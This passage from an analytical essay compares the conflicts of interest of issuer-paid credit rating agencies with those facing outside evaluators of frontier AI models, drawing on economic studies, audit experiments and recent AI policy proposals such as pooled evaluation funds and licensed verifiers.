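Suppose good and bad investments are equally common, the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of bad investments default while good ones never do. When the analysis indicates a bad investment, the chance of default is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If the agency's future profits are worth $4 million, a lie costs it $800,000 on average, so it will tell the truth even if it has to give up a $500,000 fee.

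Now suppose that house prices are rising and most struggling borrowers can refinance, so that only a tenth of bad investments default. The chance of exposure falls to 8% and the expected cost of lying to $320,000, so the same agency now lies for the same fee. Booms also tend to raise the fee. Some investors in the model take ratings at face value, and the more of them there are, the more an issuer can earn from a good rating and will pay for one.

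Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after an investment defaults, which they admit is somewhat extreme. Moody's defended its 2006 ratings by arguing that nobody had anticipated the downturn. If such defences succeed half the time, q falls by half, and the agency in the example would lie even without a boom.

The inequality also helps to separate the effects of payment, appointment and competition. A fee does harm when it depends on the rating, and it depends on the rating because the issuer can choose the agency. Competition has mixed effects. A second good rating adds less to a security's price than the first, so two rival agencies earn smaller fees and have less to gain from lying, but each also has smaller future profits to protect.

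In the model, two honest agencies serve the market worse than one, because an issuer who can approach both has more chances to shop for a favorable rating. Two honest agencies still serve the market better than a single dishonest one.

The temptation to favor a client grows with the client's size. Bolton and colleagues cite He, Qian and Strahan, who found that mortgage securities sold by large issuers between 2004 and 2006 later lost more value than those sold by small ones. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so each of them is a large client for an evaluator of those models.

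### The same choice without a fee

An evaluator that takes no money can face the same inequality. Let A be the value it places on next year's access to a developer's unreleased models, and let d be the amount by which a harsh report lowers its chance of getting that access. If R is now the value of the evaluator's reputation, it gains by softening the report when

d × A > q × R

An evaluator might measure gains and losses by how much useful safety research it could do, rather than in dollars. Suppose it values next year's access at 100 and its reputation at 200. It expects a 95% chance of keeping its access after a mild report and a 70% chance after a harsh one, and it thinks outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering that it softened its findings. Softening them has an expected gain of 25 and an expected loss of 20, so the evaluator has an incentive to do it even without a fee.

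Small changes in these made-up numbers would reverse the result. A 15% chance of exposure would do so by raising the cost to 30. A contract that guaranteed access for two years whatever the evaluator wrote would also do so, by bringing d close to zero. A developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny may also hesitate to exclude a critic who can announce the exclusion, which lowers d.

People who work for a safety non-profit presumably dislike misleading the public regardless of the consequences for themselves, which gives them another reason to report honestly. If the evaluator in the example counted misleading the public as a loss of 6, it would report honestly. But leaving out a minor criticism hardly feels like misleading anyone, and outsiders are unlikely to notice, so access probably influences details more than main conclusions. METR has admitted that it left some unflattering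 but marginal claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, which fits this pattern.

This argument shows that access can bias an evaluator as a fee can, but not that it has. Whether it has depends on how large d, A, q and R are, and nobody has measured them for AI evaluators. Economists have had more success measuring bias in credit ratings, because agencies have changed how they charge and new competitors have entered the market.

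### S&P's switch to issuer payment

Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's but not S&P, though both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match those from Moody's. Moody's serves as a benchmark because its payment model had not changed, and a general improvement in the bonds would not explain why the difference disappeared.

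S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues put the saving at $51,000 a year, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, and whose issuers therefore had more to gain from a better grade.

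This is the cleanest evidence that payment matters, and the pattern across bonds is unlikely to be chance. But the effect, a fifth of a rating category, is too small to explain how junk mortgage securities came to be rated AAA. The study also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of appointment, because S&P began to need the issuer's money and goodwill at the same time.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favorably. After Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. On this view, ratings rose because issuers had started to share information, which also made the ratings better informed.

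Both accounts could be partly right. An issuer has more reason to volunteer good news than bad, so private information might both raise ratings on average and make them more accurate. An agency could also have become better at ranking bonds while becoming slightly too generous to all of them. Similarly, an AI evaluator that gives up some independence to get the developer's training records and interview its staff may still produce a more accurate report.

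### Competition from Fitch

Before 2008, many politicians and fund managers thought more competition would fix poor ratings. Fitch's growth made it possible to test this, because it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared across industries how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as Fitch's share changed.

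Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose where Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in that share, about 14 percentage points, was associated with a rise of 0.19 rating steps, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a step. When they controlled for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics, the effect fell to about one firm in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

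Ratings also became less informative. Firms that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Ratings explained less of the difference in bond yields, too.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where something else was already pushing ratings up. They found no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profitability. They also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone, to rule out the influence of later events. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer couldn't avoid an unwelcome rating by declining to buy it.

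They concluded that competition had probably reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so weakened its incentive to protect that reputation. In the model, this corresponds to a fall in R.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They studied the same market with a different method of controlling for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. If they are right, competition did not lead agencies to inflate corporate ratings. The effect therefore looks doubtful, and even the original estimates are modest for individual bonds.

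Neither study covers structured finance, where Fitch was already a substantial competitor and issuers could easily withhold information from an agency they disliked. Results from other markets are also a reason not to generalize. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that insurance ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, who make short-term forecasts and soon learn whether they were right.

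AI has few qualified evaluators, so a second or third would probably bring useful skills. Competition would risk biasing evaluations later, if developers could choose among many interchangeable firms that each had little reputation to lose.

### Competition from an agency that investors paid

Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charged investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) examined what happened to S&P's ratings of a company after Egan-Jones began to rate it too. The study covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011.

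Xia estimated each firm's chance of default from financial data and checked how closely S&P's rating followed it. According to CFA Institute's digest (2014) of the study, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones arrived. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades than before, which suggests that they contained more news. S&P changed its behaviour only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating, which suggests that it was responding to the threat of embarrassment rather than simply copying Egan-Jones.

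Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover, so it may have picked firms whose finances were about to attract attention anyway. Xia used three further methods to test whether the new coverage caused the change. The asymmetry between high and low ratings is hard to explain unless it did.

This result and the effect of Fitch's growth together suggest that a new competitor's effect depends on who its customers are. Fitch sold ratings to the same issuers as Moody's and S&P, which gave it a reason to be generous. Egan-Jones had no such reason, and its lower ratings made S&P's mistakes easier to see, which raises q. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) finds a similar effect in a theoretical model, where an agency has more reason to be accurate when prices reveal what traders think of a borrower's credit risk.

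Investors can also have an interest in favourable ratings. Because capital rules depend on ratings, an insurer benefits from a bond with both a high yield and a good rating. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes a study that found Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, and that this link was stronger for the kinds of bond insurers usually buy.

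Investor payment has not produced better ratings overall, either. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers paid. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Since issuers paid both S&P and Fitch, payment alone cannot explain these differences.

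An agency's owners can influence it too. After Moody's listed its shares in 2000, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of the company for a decade. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which those two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate would not cover this case, because a shared shareholder linked the rater to the company it rated.

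### The defence of issuer payment

Mandel (2020) defends the existing system in *Credit Rating Agencies*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. Mandel argues that issuer payment creates an obvious conflict of interest but that nobody has found a clearly better arrangement.

In Mandel's account, mutual funds and insurers use ratings to choose bonds, while households and regulators use them to check the funds and insurers. Charging the funds for ratings would suit the funds but not the households and regulators. A fund wants a cautious rating before it buys a bond, because that lowers the price, and a slow downgrade afterwards, because that makes its portfolio look healthier. There are also fewer large funds than issuers, so an agency that upset a large fund could lose a bigger share of its income.

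The same thing could happen if AI customers paid for evaluations. A company choosing a model would want to know its faults, but one that had already rebuilt its customer service around the model might prefer not to, particularly if its clients and regulators would read the report.

Mandel adds that agencies publish detailed methods, have reputations to defend and face close scrutiny after every crisis. Most buyers want ratings from more than one agency, and investors often demand a higher yield on a bond that has only one. UL, the best-known American product-safety certifier, also charges the manufacturers whose electrical goods it tests, and that system seems to work fairly well.

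These are good reasons to doubt that a seller's fee always ruins a test. But a certifier with a published standard can run the same test on every hoverboard, and a faulty hoverboard can catch fire within weeks of its sale. Mortgage ratings involved much more judgment, and their failures took longer to appear.

Mandel's evidence from the crisis is less persuasive. Among mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the following ten years. This shows that the ratings still contained information. But the same would be true if 30% of an agency's AAA securities and 80% of its BBB securities had defaulted, and the ranking would not have helped a pension fund that had bought the AAA securities as almost riskless.

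Mandel would judge agencies by whether they follow their published methods, since nobody can predict a crisis. They did badly by that standard. Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that 98.6% of the AAA CDO tranches in a sample from 1997 to 2007 failed the agencies' own stated test for AAA. In 2003, the agencies' upward adjustments added 6% to the share of a typical deal rated AAA. In 2007, they added 18.2%.

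### S&P's ratings after the deals stopped

Douglas Lucas, who analysed CDOs at UBS during the crisis, accepts that issuer payment causes ratings shopping but doubts that abolishing such payment would make ratings accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023), he points to a period when the usual incentive had disappeared.

Banks sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 but only $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and almost none after that, so S&P no longer had any subprime deals to win. If the hope of new fees had been the only thing keeping its ratings high, S&P would be expected to have cut them quickly. Lucas compared S&P's ratings with UBS's forecasts for the bonds behind a widely traded subprime index.

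| Date | Bonds that UBS expected to lose money | Still investment grade at S&P | Rated CC, close to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 292, with at least some loss of principal | 96 (33%) | 29 (10%) |
| July 2008 | 257, with a total loss of principal | 39 (15%) | 36 (14%) |

In April, S&P still rated 24 of the 292 bonds AAA. All 257 bonds on the July list eventually lost their entire principal. By then, prices for insurance against subprime defaults also implied very heavy losses, so S&P did not need UBS's research to see that something was wrong.

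Lucas has some stake in the comparison because he worked for UBS during this period and then for Moody's, S&P's main rival. But the forecasts were right, and Lucas concedes that every agency's ratings were too high. Fitch was the most accurate, although Lucas thinks it had done more than any other agency to encourage ratings shopping.

S&P might still have been trying to please the arrangers, who could have taken other kinds of business elsewhere. Lucas replies that many investors required an S&P rating, that most companies buying one didn't care how it treated subprime bonds, and that the arrangers' own analysts were publishing gloomier forecasts. This reply is convincing about the arrangers, but less so about S&P's wish to avoid admitting how wrong its earlier ratings had been, or about investors who preferred to wait because a downgrade would have forced them to sell.

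Lucas's own explanation is that S&P had lost the ability to judge credit. For decades it could earn money from issuers, and from rules that required ratings, without being good at analysis. This suggests that the harm from issuer payment can continue after the fees stop, because an agency can't immediately recover skills it has neglected. The episode therefore doesn't show that issuer payment is harmless.

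Lucas would limit an agency's income from issuers to what it earns by selling credit research to investors. Agencies now earn about 20 times as much from issuers, so an agency would have to expand its research business enormously or give up most of its ratings income. The proposal would at least give the agency a reason to become competent. An AI evaluator may lack competence too if developers have only ever let it run shallow tests, and it would not learn to read a training log just by having an independent income.

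### The Gujarat experiment

None of these studies changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of raters and kept them the same for the rest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in India that did.

The state of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of industrial plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. A plant could avoid a strict auditor by hiring someone else, much as an arranger could choose a lenient rating agency.

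The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old system, chosen at random, and put the rest under a new one for two years. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
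- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The engineers also visited plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put them to help a client pass.

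Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came mainly from the rules and not from replacing dishonest auditors.

Better reports also led the plants to pollute less. Their emissions fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

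This is much stronger evidence than the credit rating studies, because random selection rules out most other explanations. But the researchers changed the auditors' appointment, payment and supervision together, so the effect of each change is unknown. Random assignment might have been enough alone, since it ended the plant's power to dismiss a strict auditor. Perhaps the repeat measurements had the largest effect, because they made lies easy to detect, and would have worked even if plants had kept paying. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which all started together, so it cannot explain the first year's results.

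The parts of the reform may also have depended on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no client to please has no reason to lie, but also has little reason to climb a chimney and take a proper reading. Repeat measurements discourage auditors from skipping that work. A reformer who copied only the central pool should therefore not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

Pollution is easier to check than most AI safety claims. Two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from one chimney. A second evaluator could likewise repeat a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, or check whether a developer's monitoring was switched on during a particular week. But the evaluator could not remeasure the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe, so a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion about it might simply reward evaluators for thinking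 alike.

### Why reforms of credit ratings achieved little

American reforms changed the agencies' incentives one at a time. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three big agencies that banks would have to pay for an initial review of mortgage securities whether or not they used the rating.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, because the fee no longer depends on the result. Issuers can still shop for ratings, since they can pay for a bad one and keep it private. Advance payment could also make the analysis worse. If careful work is expensive and the client can't verify it, an agency that has already been paid will do as little as possible, and its rating will be no better than a coin toss. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend combining advance payment with compulsory publication of every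 rating and official oversight of agencies' methods.

Lucas found that advance fees never rewarded strictness, because a bank that knows which agencies are strict has no reason to commission a review from them. The flat fees that Apollo and other AI evaluators charge have the same weakness, since they protect an evaluator only after a developer has chosen it.

From 2010, the SEC's amended Rule 17g-5 required arrangers of structured deals to make the data they gave a hired agency available to other agencies. The aim was to let an agency that the issuer had not chosen publish a lower rating if it thought the hired agency's was too generous. Lucas thinks the rule probably produced no such ratings, because an agency would have had to analyse a complicated deal and monitor it for years without pay.

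The rule's purpose was sensible, since Egan-Jones's effect on S&P suggests that an unwelcome second opinion can improve the first. The rule failed because information was not enough without money. AI developers that offer outside researchers free access to a model should expect the same problem if nobody funds the months of work needed to use that access well.

The most ambitious proposal was to assign agencies to structured deals, ideally at random. The Senate adopted a version sponsored by Senator Al Franken, and the final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study the idea and act on it. The SEC never implemented it, which Bush blames for the limited success of the American reforms. In 2020, according to Mandel, the SEC's advisers were still discussing other ways to pay for ratings.

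Opponents of assignment had serious objections. An agency sure of its share of deals would have no reason to do more than an average job, and Lucas expects it to concentrate on cutting costs. Mandel adds that agencies might rate everything too low to avoid embarrassing downgrades later. Somebody would also have to decide which agencies belonged on the list. Judging them by defaults could take a full economic cycle. Counting their qualified analysts instead would admit mediocre agencies. If the government kept the list, an agency might hesitate to downgrade the government's own debt.

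The Gujarat experiment answers part of this question. It assigned auditors at random, repeated their measurements and later paid them for accuracy, which gave them a reason to work carefully. Credit ratings can't be checked as quickly, but a regulator could have a second agency rate a random sample of deals and investigate large differences. Agencies would still face pressure over their ratings of government debt.

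The European Union kept issuer payment but made it harder for an issuer and an agency to become too close. Its rules require two ratings for some products and a change of agency after a set period for others. Bush considers these rules more effective than the American ones and would require changes of agency for all structured products. Such changes limit how long an issuer can stay with one agency, but the issuer still chooses the next one. A second rating is useful only if the second agency is independent, and the agencies that rated CDOs were not fully independent.

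### A pooled fund for AI evaluations

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a version of the central pool for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators instead of any one company doing so. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, could provide the initial funding.

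Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie used annual spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, which gives contributions of $9.5 million to $50 million each. They note that large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. If a developer spent $200 billion, it would contribute $100 million, more than METR raised in commitments over six months. A developer that rents its computers might contribute too little under this formula, since rent isn't capital spending, so the fund would need a broader definition of spending.

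A pool of this size would let evaluators hire staff without depending on a few donors or a single developer, and a company that disliked a report could not cancel the next contract. The plan also limits how long an evaluator can work with one company, so that neither becomes too comfortable with the other.

Developers would still have influence over the fund. If five companies contributed equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. That is much less leverage than a sole client has, but it would still put pressure on the fund's managers. A legal duty to contribute would be safer than a voluntary promise.

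Access is the larger gap. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have enough access, and they suggest encrypted analysis and secure testing environments to protect the developer's secrets. They also propose a protected channel for evaluators to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. These measures are useful, but they do not establish who decides how much access is enough.

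Suppose the fund assigns METR to examine OpenAI. OpenAI no longer pays or picks METR, but if it still decides which logs METR may read and which employees METR may interview, a harsh report this year could mean fewer logs next year. In that case, d × A in the inequality is as large as before. Pooling might make OpenAI's influence harder to notice, because the public would see an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid.

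The fund could reduce this influence by having each developer agree to a standard list of records, models and interviews before it knew which evaluator it would get. Later evaluators would receive the same list, so an evaluator would not get more access by being agreeable. If a developer withheld something on the list, the evaluator could say so publicly, and the fund could send a second team to repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

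A voluntary fund can copy the random assignment, central payment and repeat visits used in Gujarat, but a developer could still refuse to join or leave after a year of bad results. The Gujarat plants could not opt out, because the law required the audit regardless of who carried it out.

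## Who relies on evaluation claims and whether errors come to light

A law can make audits hard to avoid, as it did in Gujarat, but it can also create demand for uninformative audits. Critics of the rating agencies think this happened with credit ratings. People who reject the comparison with AI can argue that no general rule requires anyone to buy a model with a good system card, though that may change. They can also argue that customers soon discover a bad model, but this is true of only some of the claims developers make.

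### How rules created demand for ratings

The term "regulatory license" comes from the law professor Frank Partnoy, who tried to explain in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) why rating agencies were prospering while their ratings grew less informative. Unlike a film critic, a rating agency can do without readers who find its opinions useful if the law makes its ratings valuable regardless of how informative they are. From the mid-1970s, the SEC and other regulators wrote many rules that depended on ratings, and they recognised only a handful of agencies whose ratings counted. In Partnoy's account, the agencies moved from selling information to the more lucrative business of selling regulatory licenses. A Moody's executive himself complained in 1995 that the use of ratings in regulation was a "chronic sickness" in the business.

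The timing fits Partnoy's theory, but it also fits the theory that issuer payment was to blame, because S&P began charging issuers for corporate ratings in 1974. Ratings also never became completely uninformative. Even in 2006, mortgage securities with higher ratings later defaulted less often than those with lower ratings. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that demand for ratings no longer depended on their accuracy.

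In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) model how regulation can lead to inflated ratings. In their model, issuers pay the agency, which generally publishes informative ratings when a high rating brings little regulatory benefit. When that benefit becomes large enough, the agency stops investigating and sells inflated ratings.

A simple example shows why. Suppose an agency looks at 100 bonds, half of them good. Each good bond creates a gain of $3 million for the issuer and investors together, and each bad one a loss of $2 million. Research to tell them apart costs $20 million in all, and the agency can collect the whole net gain in fees. Rules also give the holder of any AAA bond a benefit worth *b* million dollars. If the agency does the research and gives only the good bonds a AAA, it earns

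50 × (3 + b) − 20 = 130 + 50b

If it skips the research and rates every bond AAA, it earns

50 × 3 − 50 × 2 + 100b = 50 + 100b

With no regulatory benefit, careful work earns $130 million and rubber-stamping earns $50 million. Rubber-stamping earns more once the benefit, *b*, passes 1.6. The benefit could be large in practice. Opp and colleagues give the example of banks that had to hold five times as much in reserve against a security rated BBB+ as against one rated AAA.

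Investors in this example know that the AAA rating contains no information, and they pay for it because of what it lets them do. Since nobody is deceived, the fear of exposure that restrains a rating agency in Bolton and colleagues' model does not apply here.

The remedy depends on which theory is right. Coffee (2011) observes in *Ratings Reform* that people who blame conflicts of interest want to make agencies more liable or limit issuers' choice of agency, while people who blame regulatory licences want to repeal the rules. Congress also tried repeal in 2010, when it told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. Partnoy (2017) found in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that many references remained and that regulated institutions still relied on ratings mechanically. Partnoy warned policymakers in other fields that such arrangements are hard to undo once regulators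 have deferred to private bodies. AI policymakers can still act on this warning because they have not yet written most of their rules.

### Private ratings at American insurers

American state regulators use credit ratings to set how much capital a life insurer must hold against each bond it owns. In 2024, more than 152,000 securities received their official risk category from an agency's rating, usually automatically, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026).

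A growing number of these ratings are private, meaning the agency shows them only to the issuer or a few investors. They reduce an insurer's capital requirement just as public ratings do. *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025) reported that in late 2024 private ratings backed 23% of the investments of US life insurers linked to private equity firms and 8% of those of other life insurers. Outsiders cannot check these ratings, which makes shopping for a favorable rating easier, and they come mostly from smaller agencies that may have commercial reasons to be generous. Aquilina and colleagues warned that insurers could end up with too little capital. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published their paper in October 2025, but the views in it are their own.

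In 2017 insurance regulators proposed finer capital charges, which would cost some insurers much more than others. Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found in *Market Knows Best* that the insurers facing larger increases took up private ratings much more. Insurers say they use these ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but if that were the only motive, both groups should have taken them up at about the same rate. Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025.

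Drexler and Polacek also compared defaults between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds were 0.5% more likely to default than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, the difference expected if their ratings were one notch too high. Among investment-grade bonds the difference was 1.3%, or three notches. Insurers earned an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on the privately rated bonds, but this partly compensated them for holding bonds that were hard to sell, so the extra yield alone would overstate how inflated the ratings were.

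The extra yield suggests that investors knew these bonds were riskier than their grades. This is close to what Opp and colleagues' model predicts, where a rating is valuable for its effect on capital even when the buyer does not believe it. Investors paid for these ratings, which were still inflated because the investors wanted them to be, so making customers pay for AI evaluation may not fix it either.

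Researchers at Columbia reached a similar conclusion about private ratings, which by their count covered 12% of life insurers' bond portfolios, Institutional Investor reported. KBRA's *Private Credit* disputes that there is cause for alarm, but KBRA is a rating agency with a financial interest in the question. Regulators have been slow to act. In 2024 they decided to let their staff challenge implausible ratings starting in January 2026. Drexler and Polacek list the change as in effect, but KBRA said in June that it had been delayed. Regulators also hoped to finish a system for checking the rating agencies by the end of 2026.

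### The White House Accord

AI has no equivalent of these capital rules, but governments and companies are building arrangements in which an outside evaluator's report could acquire official weight. The most prominent in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use.
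- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The National Law Review notes that the Accord doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor, give the government a role in selecting one, or require anyone to publish the audit. It also doesn't prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

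The White House announced on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. A company can therefore choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check, and it may pass over an auditor who would have insisted on strict ones. Rating agencies, by contrast, already had their own published scales when an arranger approached them.

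A clean audit under the Accord brings no legal benefit, but the company can cite it to customers and officials, who may never see the audit report. The Accord also suggests that governments may eventually turn its steps into law. If they did without adding rules about who may audit and who chooses the auditor, a company could meet a legal duty with a private opinion from a firm it had picked.

### Laws on outside evaluation

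The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, already gives outside evaluation some legal weight. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that might pose a systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The arrangement resembles issuer-paid ratings in that the developer chooses the evaluator. But the AI Office receives the developer's report and can run its own evaluation, whereas bank regulators mostly took credit ratings as given.

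California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. They require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. California also requires developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a model's risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, so the laws create little demand for favourable reports.

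The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create such demand. A federal under secretary would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. These organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety policies adequately reduce catastrophic risks. The legislation tracker PRIA lists a threshold of $5 billion in revenue, annual audits and conflict-of-interest rules for the verifiers. The bill would also override state laws on AI audits and risk disclosure (BillTrack50). The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

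Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, stresses that verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unsound. This power is valuable if officials are willing to use it and explain why. Partnoy complains that American regulators inspect the rating agencies every year and report many failures, but refuse to name the agencies responsible.

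Competition is riskier because if the law guaranteed every verifier a market and let each developer choose its own, verifiers would be in much the same position as the rating agencies after the mid-1970s. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules could reduce this risk, but rules about shareholdings and side payments would not be enough. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, as Congress once wanted the SEC to do for structured finance. That would be much easier to include in the original law than to add after an industry had grown up around free choice.

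| Arrangement | Who appoints the outside evaluator? | What does a good report bring? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | No legal benefit, but reassurance for its board and the public |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, subject to requirements on qualifications and independence | Help in showing compliance with the AI Act |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | No special legal benefit |
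| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The evaluator would need a federal licence | Evidence that the developer's safety policy meets the federal standard |

None of these arrangements has nearly as much effect as capital rules, which made a better grade worth money on every bond. Under current law, the "no counterpart" view is right about regulatory reliance, with the EU code as the main but mild exception.

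### How insurers and business buyers might use the claims

People can also rely on a rating when no rule requires it. Insurers are a good test, because they lose money if they believe a false assurance. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, a Fortune commentary by Freedman and Hadfield (2026), argues that insurers find it difficult to cover catastrophic AI risks because no trusted third party assesses those risks. If so, insurers are not treating a system card as a AAA rating. Freedman runs Fathom and has an interest in describing such a gap, but the argument is plausible, because a developer's assurance that a disaster is unlikely is a poor basis for setting a premium.

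Freedman and Hadfield hope that licensed verifiers would make an insurance market possible. Developers would then want a good report to get cheaper cover, a benefit much like *b* in the example above. This could work better than life insurers' reliance on private ratings. An inflated rating lets a life insurer hold less capital, but a company that insures OpenAI against accidents pays the claims if the verifier was too lenient, so it has a reason to find a strict one. The incentive weakens for the worst disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. If $50 billion in damage would bankrupt it, $5 trillion would cost it no more.

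Business customers rely on developers' claims in different ways. A software team that reads a benchmark score and then tries the model uses the score as a hint. A purchasing department that files the system card as proof that somebody checked the model needs to have the document more than it needs the document to be accurate. A fund manager who could buy only investment-grade bonds needed a rating in the same way. If regulators or corporate lawyers start asking for such documents, more customers will use system cards as proof of checking, even if no law mentions them.

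### How quickly errors show

When an issuer misses a bond payment, investors know it and can look up the bond's rating. One default proves little, because even a good AAA bond can fail, but many defaults together can show that ratings were wrong. Drexler and Polacek had data on about 10,000 privately rated securities, so a difference of half a percentage point in default rates would mean roughly 50 extra defaults. That is enough to reveal a one-notch error, though it took years of data.

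Buyers' own trials serve the same purpose for short AI tasks. Suppose an AI agent fails at 5% of its tasks without any obvious sign. A company that gives it 200 short tasks and checks them all will find about ten failures, and will soon know if the developer promised something better. If each task takes an agent days and an expert nearly as long to check, the company may test only ten, which leaves a 60% chance of seeing no failures at all. The checker will also miss some failures, because a subtle fault in a large piece of software may do no harm until months after the purchase.

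Even a long record does little to show whether a developer's claims about catastrophic risk are accurate. Suppose a developer claims that each of its models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, when the true figure is 3%. There would still be a 74% chance of no disaster after ten models, compared with 90% if the claim were right, so ten releases without a disaster would barely help an outsider detect the error.

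Smaller accidents are more informative because they happen more often. They can test the narrower claims that a safety case depends on, such as that a test environment is sealed or that the developer's monitors will notice an intrusion, but they cannot directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

### The incidents of summer 2026

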